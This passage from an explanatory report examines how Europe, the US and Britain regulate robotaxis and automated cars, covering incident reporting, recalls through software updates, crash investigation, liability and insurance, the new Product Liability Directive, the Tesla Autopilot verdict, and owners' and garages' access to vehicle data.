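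In Europe, the power to impose such limits lies mainly with the authority that grants the operating permission, such as a German state authority. The general vehicle approval regulation also lets national authorities order a manufacturer to correct a dangerous vehicle, and restrict sales or require a recall if the manufacturer fails to act. An order against a robotaxi service in one country would not automatically stop the same cars in another, so authorities there need to learn quickly of the order and the evidence for it.

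### When the whole fleet stops

Waymo's cars stopped across San Francisco during the power cut of December 2025 because of a backlog of requests to remote staff, according to the company. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. They eventually finished their trips, and Waymo later updated the software to handle dark signals better.

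The stopped cars were dangerous even without a crash, since any of them could have blocked an ambulance. The European rules would probably treat this as minor. The list of events that manufacturers must report within a month includes failing to reach a safe stop, but these cars had stopped. Unless the manufacturer counted the power cut as leaving the ODD, the event might appear only in the yearly totals. A city should not wait that long, so its permit should require the operator to report immediately when, for example, five cars are stuck at once or one has blocked a junction for ten minutes.

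California used to learn from social media and the news that driverless cars had stopped in traffic. Its new rules require the company to report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or recover it. The company must state how many minutes the car stood there, what it tried before someone intervened, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or rail tracks, and whether other cars in the fleet stopped at the same time. Europe could adopt this list with almost no changes.

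The new rules also replaced California's reports on how often test drivers switched the system off. Companies with a testing permit must now report hard braking on roads with a limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more, if the car slows by at least 3 m/s and brakes harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer. Sudden braking for harmless objects can cause rear-end crashes, and NHTSA had investigated Cruise over such braking.

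### A software update as a recall

In an ordinary recall, a carmaker has to find the owners and persuade them to visit a garage, and some never do. Waymo owns all its cars, and between 16 and 29 June it updated every one that could drive without a human driver. Owning the cars is a great advantage when a fault could injure someone the next day.

The speed of updates also creates a risk, because one update can put a new fault into thousands of cars at once. The company should therefore install each update on a few cars first and compare them with the rest. The word "recall" can mislead, because a recalled car may stay on the road. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets throughout the recall, and its halt on freeway driving protected road workers between 19 May and 25 June.

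European authorities must assess any change that affects the approved system before the manufacturer installs it, so they have to balance speed against scrutiny when a fault needs fixing. They can ease this by restricting where the cars drive. If a fault occurs only on motorways, for example, the authority can keep the cars off them and take several weeks to examine the update without exposing anyone to the fault.

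California will lift its ban when Waymo has shown that its corrective actions work. The DMV has not published a figure for this. The authority should count closures rather than distance driven, because a car can cover thousands of kilometres of open freeway without meeting a closure. By the same reasoning as for deaths per kilometre, a fleet that passes 300 closures in a row without an error has shown with 95% confidence that it fails at no more than about one in 100. Showing a rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 closures. If 50 test cars with specialists on board each passed two closures a night, they would need three nights for the first figure and a month for the second. The closures must also vary, and after any software change the authority would have to decide whether to restart the count.

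A cautious authority would then lift the restriction in stages. It could first allow a small number of cars by day, on stretches without planned roadworks, and add night driving later. Waymo's return to freeways in the summer was also gradual, but the company set the stages itself.

### Who should investigate crashes

Approval authorities look for a defect they can order someone to fix. Crash investigators also examine the road, the operator and the authority's own decisions. In the United States, separate agencies do these two jobs. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, and the crash investigator, NTSB, both opened investigations into the driving software. The NTSB can issue recommendations but cannot order a recall.

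ETSC wants Europe to treat crashes with automated and assisted driving more like aviation incidents, with an independent investigation and public findings. Its main argument is that faulty software affects every vehicle running it, not just the one that crashed. It raised the issue again after the NTSB began investigating a crash in Texas on 24 June, in which a Tesla, reportedly in self-driving mode, hit a house and killed a woman. If this happened in a country that had accepted the Dutch approval of Tesla's system, ETSC says, it is not clear who would lead an investigation or whether other countries would hear of it. On 1 July, Switzerland asked RDW whether it would analyse the monitoring data for such countries. RDW answered that it would discuss the situation with the country's authorities.

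RDW would also be judging its own approval. EU law requires independent safety investigations of serious accidents in aviation, rail and shipping, but not in road transport.

One objection to a new investigation body is that some countries already have investigators, such as the Dutch Safety Board, which published a study of driver assistance in 2019. But a national board may have no access to data that a foreign manufacturer stores elsewhere. Another objection is that investigations can be slow. The NTSB took about two years to reach its findings on Ford's BlueCruise, and the system stayed in use during that time. An approval authority would therefore still have a duty to restrict a dangerous system straight away.

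Criminal law is a harder obstacle. After a fatal crash, prosecutors may seize the car, and engineers may refuse to speak openly if their statements could convict them. Aviation law limits the use of investigators' interviews for other purposes, and a body investigating road crashes would need similar protection. Victims' families may reasonably object if the interviews would help their case.

A European body could not investigate every road death, but it could limit the cost by taking only those in which an automated or assisted system was active shortly before the crash and the same software runs in many other cars. A small team with a legal right to the manufacturer's data, working with national police and safety boards, would be enough to start. That right matters most, because without it the team would depend on the manufacturer to hand the data over, as the DMV did with Cruise.

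## Deciding who pays and who is punished after a crash

In Europe, the car's insurer pays most crash victims without waiting for investigators to decide whether the software, the driver or the maker was to blame. Blame matters mainly later, when the insurer tries to recover the money. The main exception is the person in the driver's seat, whose own insurer may owe them nothing for their injuries.

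### Who was driving

In a Level 2 car the human is always the driver, and in a Level 4 car there may be no driver. Level 3 is harder. Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, treats whoever switches the system on as the driver, even while the system steers. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system asks, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer work as intended. For example, if smoke is coming out of the bonnet, the lack of a request from the system is no defence.

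The car's records often settle who is responsible, and the first reports can be wrong. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas in June 2026, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That makes it much harder to blame the software for the speed.

### The victim's claim against the insurer

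European law has three ways of making someone pay for damage. Under fault liability, the victim must show that someone was careless. Under strict liability, a person is liable simply because they keep something dangerous, such as a car. Product liability is also strict, but it applies only if the product was defective. Fault liability is harder to use when a driverless car crashes, since there may be no careless person to find.

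Germany relies mainly on the keeper's strict liability. The keeper can escape it only in cases of force majeure, which Bezzenberger (2007), in *StVG-Schema*, defines as an event that has nothing to do with the car's operation and that nobody could foresee or prevent. A software error comes from the car itself, so it does not qualify. The driver is also liable unless she proves that she was not careless. The keeper's strict liability does not normally cover vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, but in 2021 German lawmakers extended it to autonomous ones, such as slow shuttle buses.

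Germany caps strict liability for injuries and deaths at €10 million per crash if an automated system was driving, twice the usual amount. If a driverless bus crashed and seriously injured 20 people, the cap would leave them an average of €500,000 each, which is too little for someone who needs lifelong care. Claims based on fault have no cap, but the victims would have to identify someone who was careless.

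France protects victims more fully than Germany, where courts reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame. Under a 1985 French law known as the *loi Badinter*, the insurer of any motor vehicle involved must fully compensate injured pedestrians, cyclists and passengers for their injuries. The insurer can refuse only if the victim's fault was inexcusable and the sole cause of the crash. If the victim is under 16 or over 70, it can refuse only if they deliberately sought the injury. Force majeure is no defence.

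The EU's Motor Insurance Directive requires every car to have liability insurance and lets victims claim directly from the insurer. The insurance must cover at least €6.45 million per crash for injuries, unless a country sets the minimum per victim. The directive also covers automated vehicles but, according to the annex to Evas and Heflich's report, does not harmonise the rules on who is liable. Compensation for the same injury can therefore differ widely between countries.

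### The person in the driver's seat

Liability insurance pays people whom the keeper or driver has harmed, so it does not cover a driver who injures herself. German law also bars anyone who was operating the vehicle from claiming under the keeper's strict liability, and Universität Augsburg's teaching notes on the Act give the driver as the typical case. The person who activates a Level 3 system counts as the driver, so this exclusion applies to her even if the system drove into a wall while she was legally reading a book. French law leaves her in much the same position if no other vehicle was involved.

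An injured driver can still claim from the maker if the car was defective. She may also have health insurance, and many German insurers sell extra cover for the driver's own injuries. A buyer of a Level 3 car should check for that cover, because the sales brochure probably won't mention the gap in cover.

A robotaxi passenger is much better off because she does not operate the vehicle and can therefore claim from the keeper's insurer, as a pedestrian can.

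### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

Anyone seeking compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence needs product liability law, which the EU has rewritten for the first time in almost 40 years. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives 9 December, the date in the original text before it was corrected. Cars already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. If 4% of cars are replaced each year, about four in five cars on the road in 2031 will still be under the old law.

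The directive counts software as a product, however the maker delivers it. A supplier of driving software is therefore liable alongside the carmaker for defects in it, and a victim can claim full compensation from either. If a company outside the EU makes the software, the victim can also claim from the importer or the company's authorised representative in the EU. This would matter for the Chinese software in Zagreb's robotaxis.

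A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings alone do not make a dangerous product safe. According to the directive's introduction, courts should also consider foreseeable misuse, including the behaviour of users who lose concentration. This weakens a carmaker's defence that its manual contained a warning to watch the road. A recall counts as evidence but does not by itself prove a defect, and neither does a later update that improves the car. If such an update were enough to prove a defect, carmakers would have a reason to delay safety updates.

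Updates also weaken the maker's best traditional defence, that the product was not defective when it left the factory. The maker cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A court can reduce an injured owner's compensation if she failed to install an update that would have prevented her injury.

### Proving a defect inside a neural network

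The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. When a neural network drives the car, this could require experts, time and the manufacturer's data, so the directive makes proof easier in two ways.

A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. Trade secrets do not block this, though the court can restrict who sees them. The court can also require the maker to present technical data in an understandable form, so handing over raw sensor logs may not be enough.

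Second, the court must presume a defect in some situations:

- The maker does not disclose the evidence.
- The car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A car without the data recorder that the law requires is one example.
- The car obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, for example by steering into a wall on a clear, dry day.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Even if none of these facts has been established, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works.

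The maker can rebut every presumption. It might replay the crash in simulation and show that an alert human could not have stopped in time either. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the simulator matches the real car, so the comparisons between the two that a type-approval authority asks for could also be used in court.

### The defences that remain

Compliance with the law protects a maker only if the legal rule itself caused the defect. Type-approval is therefore no general shield.

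The most important remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A maker might argue this about a neural network that confuses a cyclist with a shadow in some rare light. However, the test under the directive is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, and it applies for as long as the maker controls the product. Once one car has made the mistake and the maker can update the others, the defence will be hard to use for later crashes. Countries may also abolish the defence, and Finland intends to keep excluding it.

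A third party's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. If a defective car and a careless driver together injure a pedestrian, the pedestrian can claim full compensation from the maker, which can then claim against the driver. The maker may owe less if the pedestrian was also careless.

Claims must start within three years of the victim learning of the damage, the defect and the liable company, and normally within ten years of the car's sale. The average car in the EU is about 12 years old, so many cars will still be on the road and receiving updates after the ten years end. The ten years start again after a "substantial modification", such as an update that raises the risk by adding a function the original risk assessment did not foresee. For the same reason, a car sold in 2024 that gains self-driving through an update in 2027 might come under the new directive. The directive's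 introduction supports this reading, but makers will probably contest it.

Companies cannot claim at all, and people cannot claim for property they use only for work or for damage to the defective car itself.

### Most countries are late

Every member state must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia the furthest along. Seven, including France, had only taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Some have probably caught up during the autumn.

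The delay matters because a victim cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private company. In a country that is late in adopting the directive, courts have to interpret the old law to match it as closely as they can, and a victim who still loses out might have to sue the state.

Countries may not make the rules stricter or milder, but their draft laws already differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden describe the "excessive difficulties" of proof in softer terms, which could make the presumptions easier to trigger. The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether this wording is allowed.

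### When the insurer goes after the maker

After paying the victim, the insurer takes over the victim's rights, and the directive expressly allows it to use them against the maker. The Research Services of the German Bundestag consider victims well protected, but call how to divide responsibility between insurers and makers the biggest open problem for bringing automated cars to market in Germany.

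Whether an insurer sues the maker depends mostly on the size of the claim. Suppose the insurer has paid €300,000, and experts and lawyers would cost €60,000, which it cannot recover. Suing makes sense if its chance of winning is better than 20%. With the same costs, suing over a €5,000 claim for a dented door never makes sense. Without a cheaper procedure, motor insurers, and car owners through their premiums, will keep paying for software errors that cause minor damage. An insurer and a maker could avoid lawsuits by agreeing that the maker will refund a fixed share of every claim that arises while its system is driving, though the insurer would still need to know whether the system was driving.

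### Britain's model

Britain also makes the insurer pay first, but its rule covers the person in the driver's seat as well. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must compensate everyone who is hurt. It can then claim from whoever is responsible, such as the maker. The authorised self-driving entity is still accountable to the regulator for how the car drives.

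The insurer owes the driver nothing if the crash happened entirely because she carelessly let the car drive itself when she should not have. The policy can also exclude her own claim if she skipped an update that she should have known was critical to safety. The insurer still pays other victims, but may then recover the money from her.

The scheme has hardly been used so far because the full regime has not started. It also leaves the insurer with the harder task of claiming against the maker. That claim rests largely on a 1987 law that copied the old EU rules, and the insurer will not have the new directive's help with evidence.

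### One crash under three laws

Suppose that in 2029 a private Level 3 car is driving itself through a town at dusk while its owner, Lena, reads in the driver's seat. The software fails to recognise Paul, a cyclist without lights. The car hits him without asking Lena to take over, then runs into a wall. Paul's injuries cost €400,000 and his bicycle €2,000. Lena's injuries cost €80,000. A court would put 25% of the blame on Paul for riding without lights. To keep the comparison simple, assume that losses are valued the same everywhere, health insurers play no part, and the maker can use Paul's fault against anyone who claims on his behalf.

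| | Germany | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul receives from Lena's motor insurer | €301,500 | €401,500 | €301,500 |
| Lena receives from her motor insurer | Nothing | Nothing | €80,000 |
| If the defect is proved, the maker pays | €301,500 to the insurer, €80,000 to Lena | €301,500 to the insurer, €80,000 to Lena | €381,500 to the insurer |
| If the defect is not proved, Lena is left with | €80,000 in losses | €80,000 in losses | No losses |

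French law ignores Paul's carelessness for his injuries but takes it into account for his bicycle, so he receives €400,000 for the injuries and €1,500 for the bicycle. The French insurer bears the extra €100,000 because the directive lets the maker rely on Paul's fault, which the insurer could not do.

If the claimants prove the defect, the maker pays €381,500 in all three countries. If they fail, in Britain the loss falls on an insurer with thousands of policies, while in Germany and France part of it falls on the injured woman, who did what the system allowed. She could buy insurance against this, but the British solution is better because it protects her even if she has not read her policy.

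If the car had asked Lena to take over ten seconds earlier and she had kept reading, Paul would receive the same amount in Germany and France. Lena's claim against the maker would shrink or disappear. If a defect had contributed, the maker would still owe Paul his full share but could try to recover some of it from Lena.

### When the crash crosses a border

A crash abroad also raises the question of which country's law applies. Suppose a robotaxi from Strasbourg, registered in France, hits a lamp post in Kehl, Germany, and injures a passenger who lives in Belgium. A German court would normally apply German law because she was hurt in Germany. A French court would apply French law under a 1971 Hague convention that France has joined and Germany has not, because only one vehicle was involved, it was registered in France and the passenger does not live in Germany. For a claim against the carmaker,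 the German court would probably apply Belgian law if the model is on sale in Belgium. The passenger's lawyer therefore has good reason to compare courts before filing.

A 2016 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee examined conflicts between national laws in cross-border crashes and how driverless cars would affect them. The problem remains, and as more claims move from drivers to manufacturers, more crashes will involve two sets of rules on choosing the law, one for traffic accidents and one for products. The new product liability directive makes that choice less important for claims against manufacturers, but only where countries have adopted it, and national law will still determine the amount paid for pain and suffering.

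### The Florida verdict against Tesla

The best-known case on driver assistance comes from Florida and concerns a Level 2 system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

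In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victims. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025). McGee settled separately.

The victims argued that the car lacked a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other trade associations in support of Tesla, answers that none of this was standard in 2019. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The brief argues that if offering some extra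 technology makes a carmaker liable for leaving out more, other carmakers will offer less.

The point about the accelerator is the strongest, because it is uncertain whether any of the three features would have stopped the car while its driver was accelerating. The claim about industry custom is weaker, because two of the features were already on sale, though rare. Since 2017 Cadillac had sold a hands-free system, Super Cruise, that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped motorways. The argument about innovation also depends on the assumption that a maker must either offer a feature without safeguards or not offer it.

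The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In August the case was still pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). That limit would be about $128 million, for a total of $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not be punished when the jury blamed the driver most. The judge had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims did not exist.

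A European court would award far less in such a case, since punitive damages play almost no role in European crash law. But if the car was defective, the new directive would have let the victims claim all their losses from Tesla, not just 33%, leaving Tesla to recover the rest from McGee. The directive would also make the argument about 2019 standards harder for a maker that can still update its cars, and it would require courts to presume a defect if a maker failed to disclose crash data as ordered.

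### Should the maker pay directly?

A European Parliament study, *A common EU approach to liability rules and insurance* (Evas, 2018), considered a more radical solution. It identified four risks that the rules of the time covered badly: software failure, network failure, hacking and programming choices. It compared leaving the law alone, reforming product liability, reforming motor insurance, and creating a new EU no-fault insurance scheme for automated vehicles, and preferred the new scheme.

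The economic figures in the assessment could not settle that choice because they do not show how many years any of the four options would save. The assessment estimates that the EU would gain about €148 billion if automated vehicles arrived five years earlier. A reform that brought them forward by one year would be worth about €30 billion as a simple proportional share, but the gain would be zero if the reform made no difference. The preference for a no-fault scheme rests on seven qualitative criteria, such as legal certainty and political acceptance.

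In its 2019 resolution on autonomous driving, the European Parliament asked the Commission to clarify who should bear the damage and to consider basing liability on the danger a vehicle creates. The EU later reformed product liability. It also revised the Motor Insurance Directive in 2021, but added no special rules for automated vehicles.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk AI and made it easier to link a careless act to what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims in Germany or France lose little, as they rarely need to prove fault. The withdrawal matters more in countries like Ireland, where crash victims usually have to show that someone was careless.

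Consumer groups want makers to bear more of the cost. Germany's consumer federation, vzbv (2017), called for the Road Traffic Act itself to make the maker strictly liable alongside the keeper, arguing that a keeper cannot inspect or improve the software. An injured pedestrian would benefit less, because the insurer already pays. The main beneficiaries would be people in Lena's position, who could claim without proving a defect, and keepers, whose premiums would no longer have to cover software errors.

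Makers object that they would become insurers of everything that happens on the road. Tesla told the Florida court that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The objection is fair at Level 2, where the driver also makes decisions, but weak at Level 4, where there is no driver. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever its cars drove themselves.

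Insurers' interests are divided. Germany's motor insurers have supported leaving liability with the vehicle's keeper, as long as they can recover money from makers. Keeper liability gives victims a single place to claim and keeps insurers in business. The main American association of car, home and business insurers co-signed the brief supporting Tesla. Its members also insure companies against product claims, so a large award against a maker can cost them money.

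### Who can be punished

Insurance covers compensation, but not a driver's fine or prison sentence. Criminal liability requires that a person, or in some countries a company, did something wrong.

In Germany, a Level 3 driver commits no offence by looking away while the system is driving as intended. If she ignores a takeover request and someone dies, prosecutors can charge her with negligent homicide, which carries up to five years in prison. At Level 4 there is no driver to charge, but the keeper must still make sure that the car follows rules unrelated to the driving itself, such as those on parking. The technical supervisor and the maker have their own duties, and a breach that injures someone could lead to a charge. Companies cannot commit crimes under German law, but they can be fined up to €10 million, or more if they profited by a larger sum.

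Since a 2021 reform, drivers in France have not been responsible for traffic offences that occur while an automated system is in control, as long as they are using it properly. They become responsible again if they do not take over when asked. The manufacturer can be criminally liable if the system injures or kills someone and the prosecutor proves that the manufacturer was at fault.

In Britain, the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and she loses the immunity if she does not respond in time to a request to take over. The regulator can fine the authorised company, order it to put things right or withdraw its authorisation. A company that hides or misstates safety information commits a crime, and a more serious one if somebody then dies or is badly hurt.

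An earlier American case shows why such rules are useful. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been careless, but the company had decided how the software responded to pedestrians and had assigned her to monitor it alone.

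Proving that one engineer was careless is harder still, because hundreds of people may work on the software and there may be no single faulty line of code. The British offence avoids this difficulty because a prosecutor only has to show what the company knew and what it told the regulator. It would not cover a company that reported honestly and still released a dangerous car. In that case, the remaining remedies would be the regulator's fines and the victims' claims for compensation.

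## Giving owners, repairers and insurers access to vehicle data

An insurer that wants to recover money from a carmaker needs to know whether the car was driving itself, and the carmaker usually holds that record. Garages, fleet operators and road authorities also depend on data carmakers control. Since September 2025, EU law has let owners send much of this data to a company of their choice. Three months later, some carmakers offered 6 data points and others well over 200, according to Frank Schlehuber of CLEPA, the European association of car parts makers, in Messe Frankfurt's *100 days of the Data Act* (2025).

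### What a car produces and who wants it

Sensors in a modern car measure wheel speed, tyre pressure and steering angle many times a second, while cameras and radar record the surroundings. Very little of this data leaves the car. A car that sends its maker 200 values of 20 bytes every five seconds transmits about 3 MB an hour. Ten cameras, each taking 30 two-megapixel pictures a second, would produce about 3 TB an hour before compression, roughly a million times as much. The maker therefore decides at the design stage what the car sends, stores or deletes.

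Garages want fault codes, mileage and signs of wear so they can order parts before the car arrives. Insurers want distance and driving style to set prices and, after a crash, a record of who was driving at the time. Fleet operators want to know where their vehicles are and when each is due for service. Road authorities want speeds and routes. In the United States, specialist companies turn car data into speed statistics, tables of trips between districts and studies of junctions with traffic lights, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Probe Data Guide*. App developers want a mix of all these data, and developers of self-driving software want camera images of rare situations.

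### Four routes out of the car

| Route | How it works | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic port | A garage plugs a tool into a socket in the car | The garage has the tool, but the maker's software decides what the tool can do |
| Maker's server, or "extended vehicle" | The car sends data to its maker, which passes them on over the internet | The maker, which also sees who asks for what |
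| Neutral server | Another company collects data from several makers' servers and offers them in one place | That company controls access, but the makers control what reaches it |
| Direct access on board | An outside company's software reads the data inside the car | The maker, unless the law requires it to open the system |

Owners, repairers and insurers usually get vehicle data through the maker's server today. The main drawback for independent firms is that the maker often sells competing services. If a garage chain requests brake data on 10,000 cars, the maker can infer that the chain is preparing a competing maintenance offer.

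A neutral server sits between carmakers and service providers and can hide the customer's identity from the maker. The European Commission's *Access to In-vehicle Data and Resources* (2017) described this arrangement, and the German marketplace Caruso now offers something similar. Caruso's customers can request data from Polestar cars, among others, according to AftermarketInsight's *Caruso partners with Polestar to unlock in-vehicle EV data for B2B fleets*. However, a neutral server can offer only the data that the maker collects.

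Direct access would let an outside firm show the driver warnings on the dashboard instead of on a phone, and use data too large to send from the vehicle. It would also put that firm's software inside a vehicle whose safety the maker has to guarantee.

### A fleet sends its data to an independent garage

A parcel company that leases 50 vans can rely on the EU's Data Act to have the maker pass the vans' data to the independent garage that services them. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025), published three days later, explains how the Act applies to cars but is not binding.

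The company is the "user" under the Act because it leases the vans. It can request the data from the maker itself or let the garage do so on its behalf, and it pays nothing for the request. Location data also reveal where the company's drivers go, so the company needs a lawful basis under data protection law to share these data.

The maker has to provide raw and pre-processed data but not information it has inferred from them. The Commission's guidance draws the line roughly like this:

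| What the garage or an insurer might want | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fault codes, mileage, tyre pressure | Yes | They describe the state of the vehicle |
| Average fuel consumption | Yes | It takes only simple arithmetic on measured values |
| Fixed date of the next service | Yes | It involves no uncertain prediction |
| Brake wear predicted by a complex model | No | But the maker must supply a simpler reading if it has one |
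| Whether driver assistance was on | Yes | It is a status |
| What the camera software recognised | No | Object detection creates new information |
| A score for driving style | No | But the speed and acceleration behind it are covered |

Whether data count as pre-processed depends mostly on what they describe. A battery temperature counts even if the maker needs complicated software to calculate it, because it is still a physical quantity. PFA's *Data Act interpretation guide* (2025), which gives the French car industry's reading, also counts engine speed, outside temperature and the results of simple arithmetic as pre-processed, so the two sides agree on the easy cases. Battery health is harder to classify because it describes the van's condition but usually comes from a model. The EU's Renewable Energy Directive separately requires makers to share it.

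In a Level 3 crash, the status row matters most to the insurer. The guidance gives it for driver assistance, and the same reasoning should cover an automated system. The owner could then ask the maker to tell her insurer when the system was on, without waiting for a lawsuit. She could not use this request to get the software's interpretation of what was in front of the car.

Raw camera images are covered in principle, but the Data Act applies only to data that the car's design allows someone to retrieve. If the car analyses an image and deletes it at once, users cannot request it. Makers can therefore limit the right of access by how they design the car. The Commission only encourages them to keep speed, location, mileage and acceleration data retrievable. Since 12 September 2026, new vehicles must be designed to give users direct access to the data, but only "where relevant and technically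 feasible".

The Act covers any data the maker can lawfully obtain without disproportionate effort, even data it does not collect, so the maker cannot refuse access just because it does not store the data.

The Act requires the maker to provide the data without undue delay and, where relevant and feasible, continuously and in real time, but it sets no deadline in days. The garage must get data of the same quality as the maker has. Schlehuber told Messe Frankfurt that one maker sends data every few seconds, while another sends it once a day or after the driver has parked. The slower service is lawful if the maker has no fresher data and could not easily get it, but not if its own dealers see the data live. A maker that offers the data through the diagnostic port cannot make the user buy a special tool.

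The garage pays a fee for the data. According to Schlehuber, one maker charges more than €30 a month for its full package and small firms about €24, apparently per vehicle. For 50 vans, the lower price is €14,400 a year, so the data would have to save €288 per van to cover it. Schlehuber says the price for small firms covers the cost of providing the data plus a margin, but Article 9(4) of the Act allows no margin for them. If each van drives 84 hours a month and sends 3 MB an hour, the maker handles about 250 MB per van, which should cost far less than €24 to transmit and store. The maker also has to pay for running the platform, but it must explain how it calculated the fee, and the garage should ask for that explanation.

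If the maker says that some of the data are trade secrets, it must identify them and try to agree on safeguards with the garage, such as a confidentiality clause. It can withhold these data if the garage does not agree to the safeguards or breaks them. Otherwise it can refuse only in exceptional cases, by showing that serious economic damage is highly likely even with safeguards, which would be hard to show for tyre pressure. It must notify the national authority if it refuses.

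If the maker refuses or stalls, the company can complain to the national authority or go to court. The garage can also take a dispute over price or terms to a certified settlement body, which must decide within 90 days. The decision is binding only if both sides agreed to that beforehand. The Commission published voluntary model terms for the contracts in November 2025, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

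The garage can use the data only for what it has agreed with the parcel company. A developer who receives data this way may use them to build a rival service but not a competing vehicle. The largest platforms, such as Alphabet and Apple, cannot receive data through this route. Under the Act, road authorities and other public bodies can demand data only in cases of exceptional need, so a city that wants everyday traffic speeds normally has to buy them.

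### The right to repair information

Besides mileage and fault codes, a garage repairing a van needs instructions, part numbers and a tool that can write to the van's computers. Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the law on vehicle approval, gives independent repairers access to these in their own right, without a request from the owner. This access is meant to put them on an equal footing with the maker's authorised repairers, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains.

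The repair chains ATU and Carglass used this law against FCA Italy, the maker of Fiat cars. Carglass replaces windscreens, which often requires recalibrating the camera behind the glass. FCA had put a "secure gateway" behind the diagnostic port that required garages to register, connect to FCA's server and pay for a subscription. On 5 October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that carmakers may not impose conditions that are not in the regulation, such as prior registration or a connection to their server.

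Noerr's *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways* reports that many people read the ruling as banning any security measure that makes access even slightly harder. Makers also had a legal duty to protect cars against cyberattacks, so the European Commission rewrote the annex on repair information in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026), which has applied since 23 June 2026. Anyone may read fault codes without identifying themselves. Makers may require a garage to identify itself for work that changes the vehicle, such as resetting a service light. For rewriting software, they may require a live connection and the identity of the individual mechanic. Makers cannot be stricter with independent garages than with their own dealers. They cannot charge for access through the car's own connections, but they may charge a justified fee for remote access.

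A new part such as a radar sensor often does not work until a tool has paired it with the car, and many garages can do this only with the carmaker's own tool. The most useful change for garages is that carmakers must give independent toolmakers the software or information they need for such jobs. This applies from 23 December 2026, but from 23 June 2027 for vehicle types first approved between September 2020 and July 2022, and from 23 June 2028 for anything that depends on a software update.

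This duty does not cover vehicle types approved before September 2020. If owners replace 4% of cars a year, at most about a quarter of the cars on the road can be of a newer type, so most independent garages will notice little change for several years. A regional association of German garages has warned that legal rights still have to be put into practice in workshops, according to Autohaus' *Freie Werkstätten im Nachteil*.

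In *Closing Shop*, the American campaigners Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) estimate what restricted repair software costs. Their survey of independent repair shops found that 88% of mechanics had turned away a job in the past year for lack of software. They estimate that buying, downloading and logging in to the maker's software takes 1.25 hours for each repair that needs it. They put the total at 83 million hours a year, worth about $12 billion, which implies a rate of about $145 an hour. The true cost could be well below $12 billion, because mechanics with a grievance were probably more likely to answer and the estimate counts every hour at the full shop rate. Even half of it would be a large cost, and drivers pay it mainly through repair bills and insurance premiums.

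### What the simplification packages changed

In 2025 the Commission proposed two simplification packages, known as omnibuses, that affect car data. When lawmakers last reported on them, neither had changed the rights described above.

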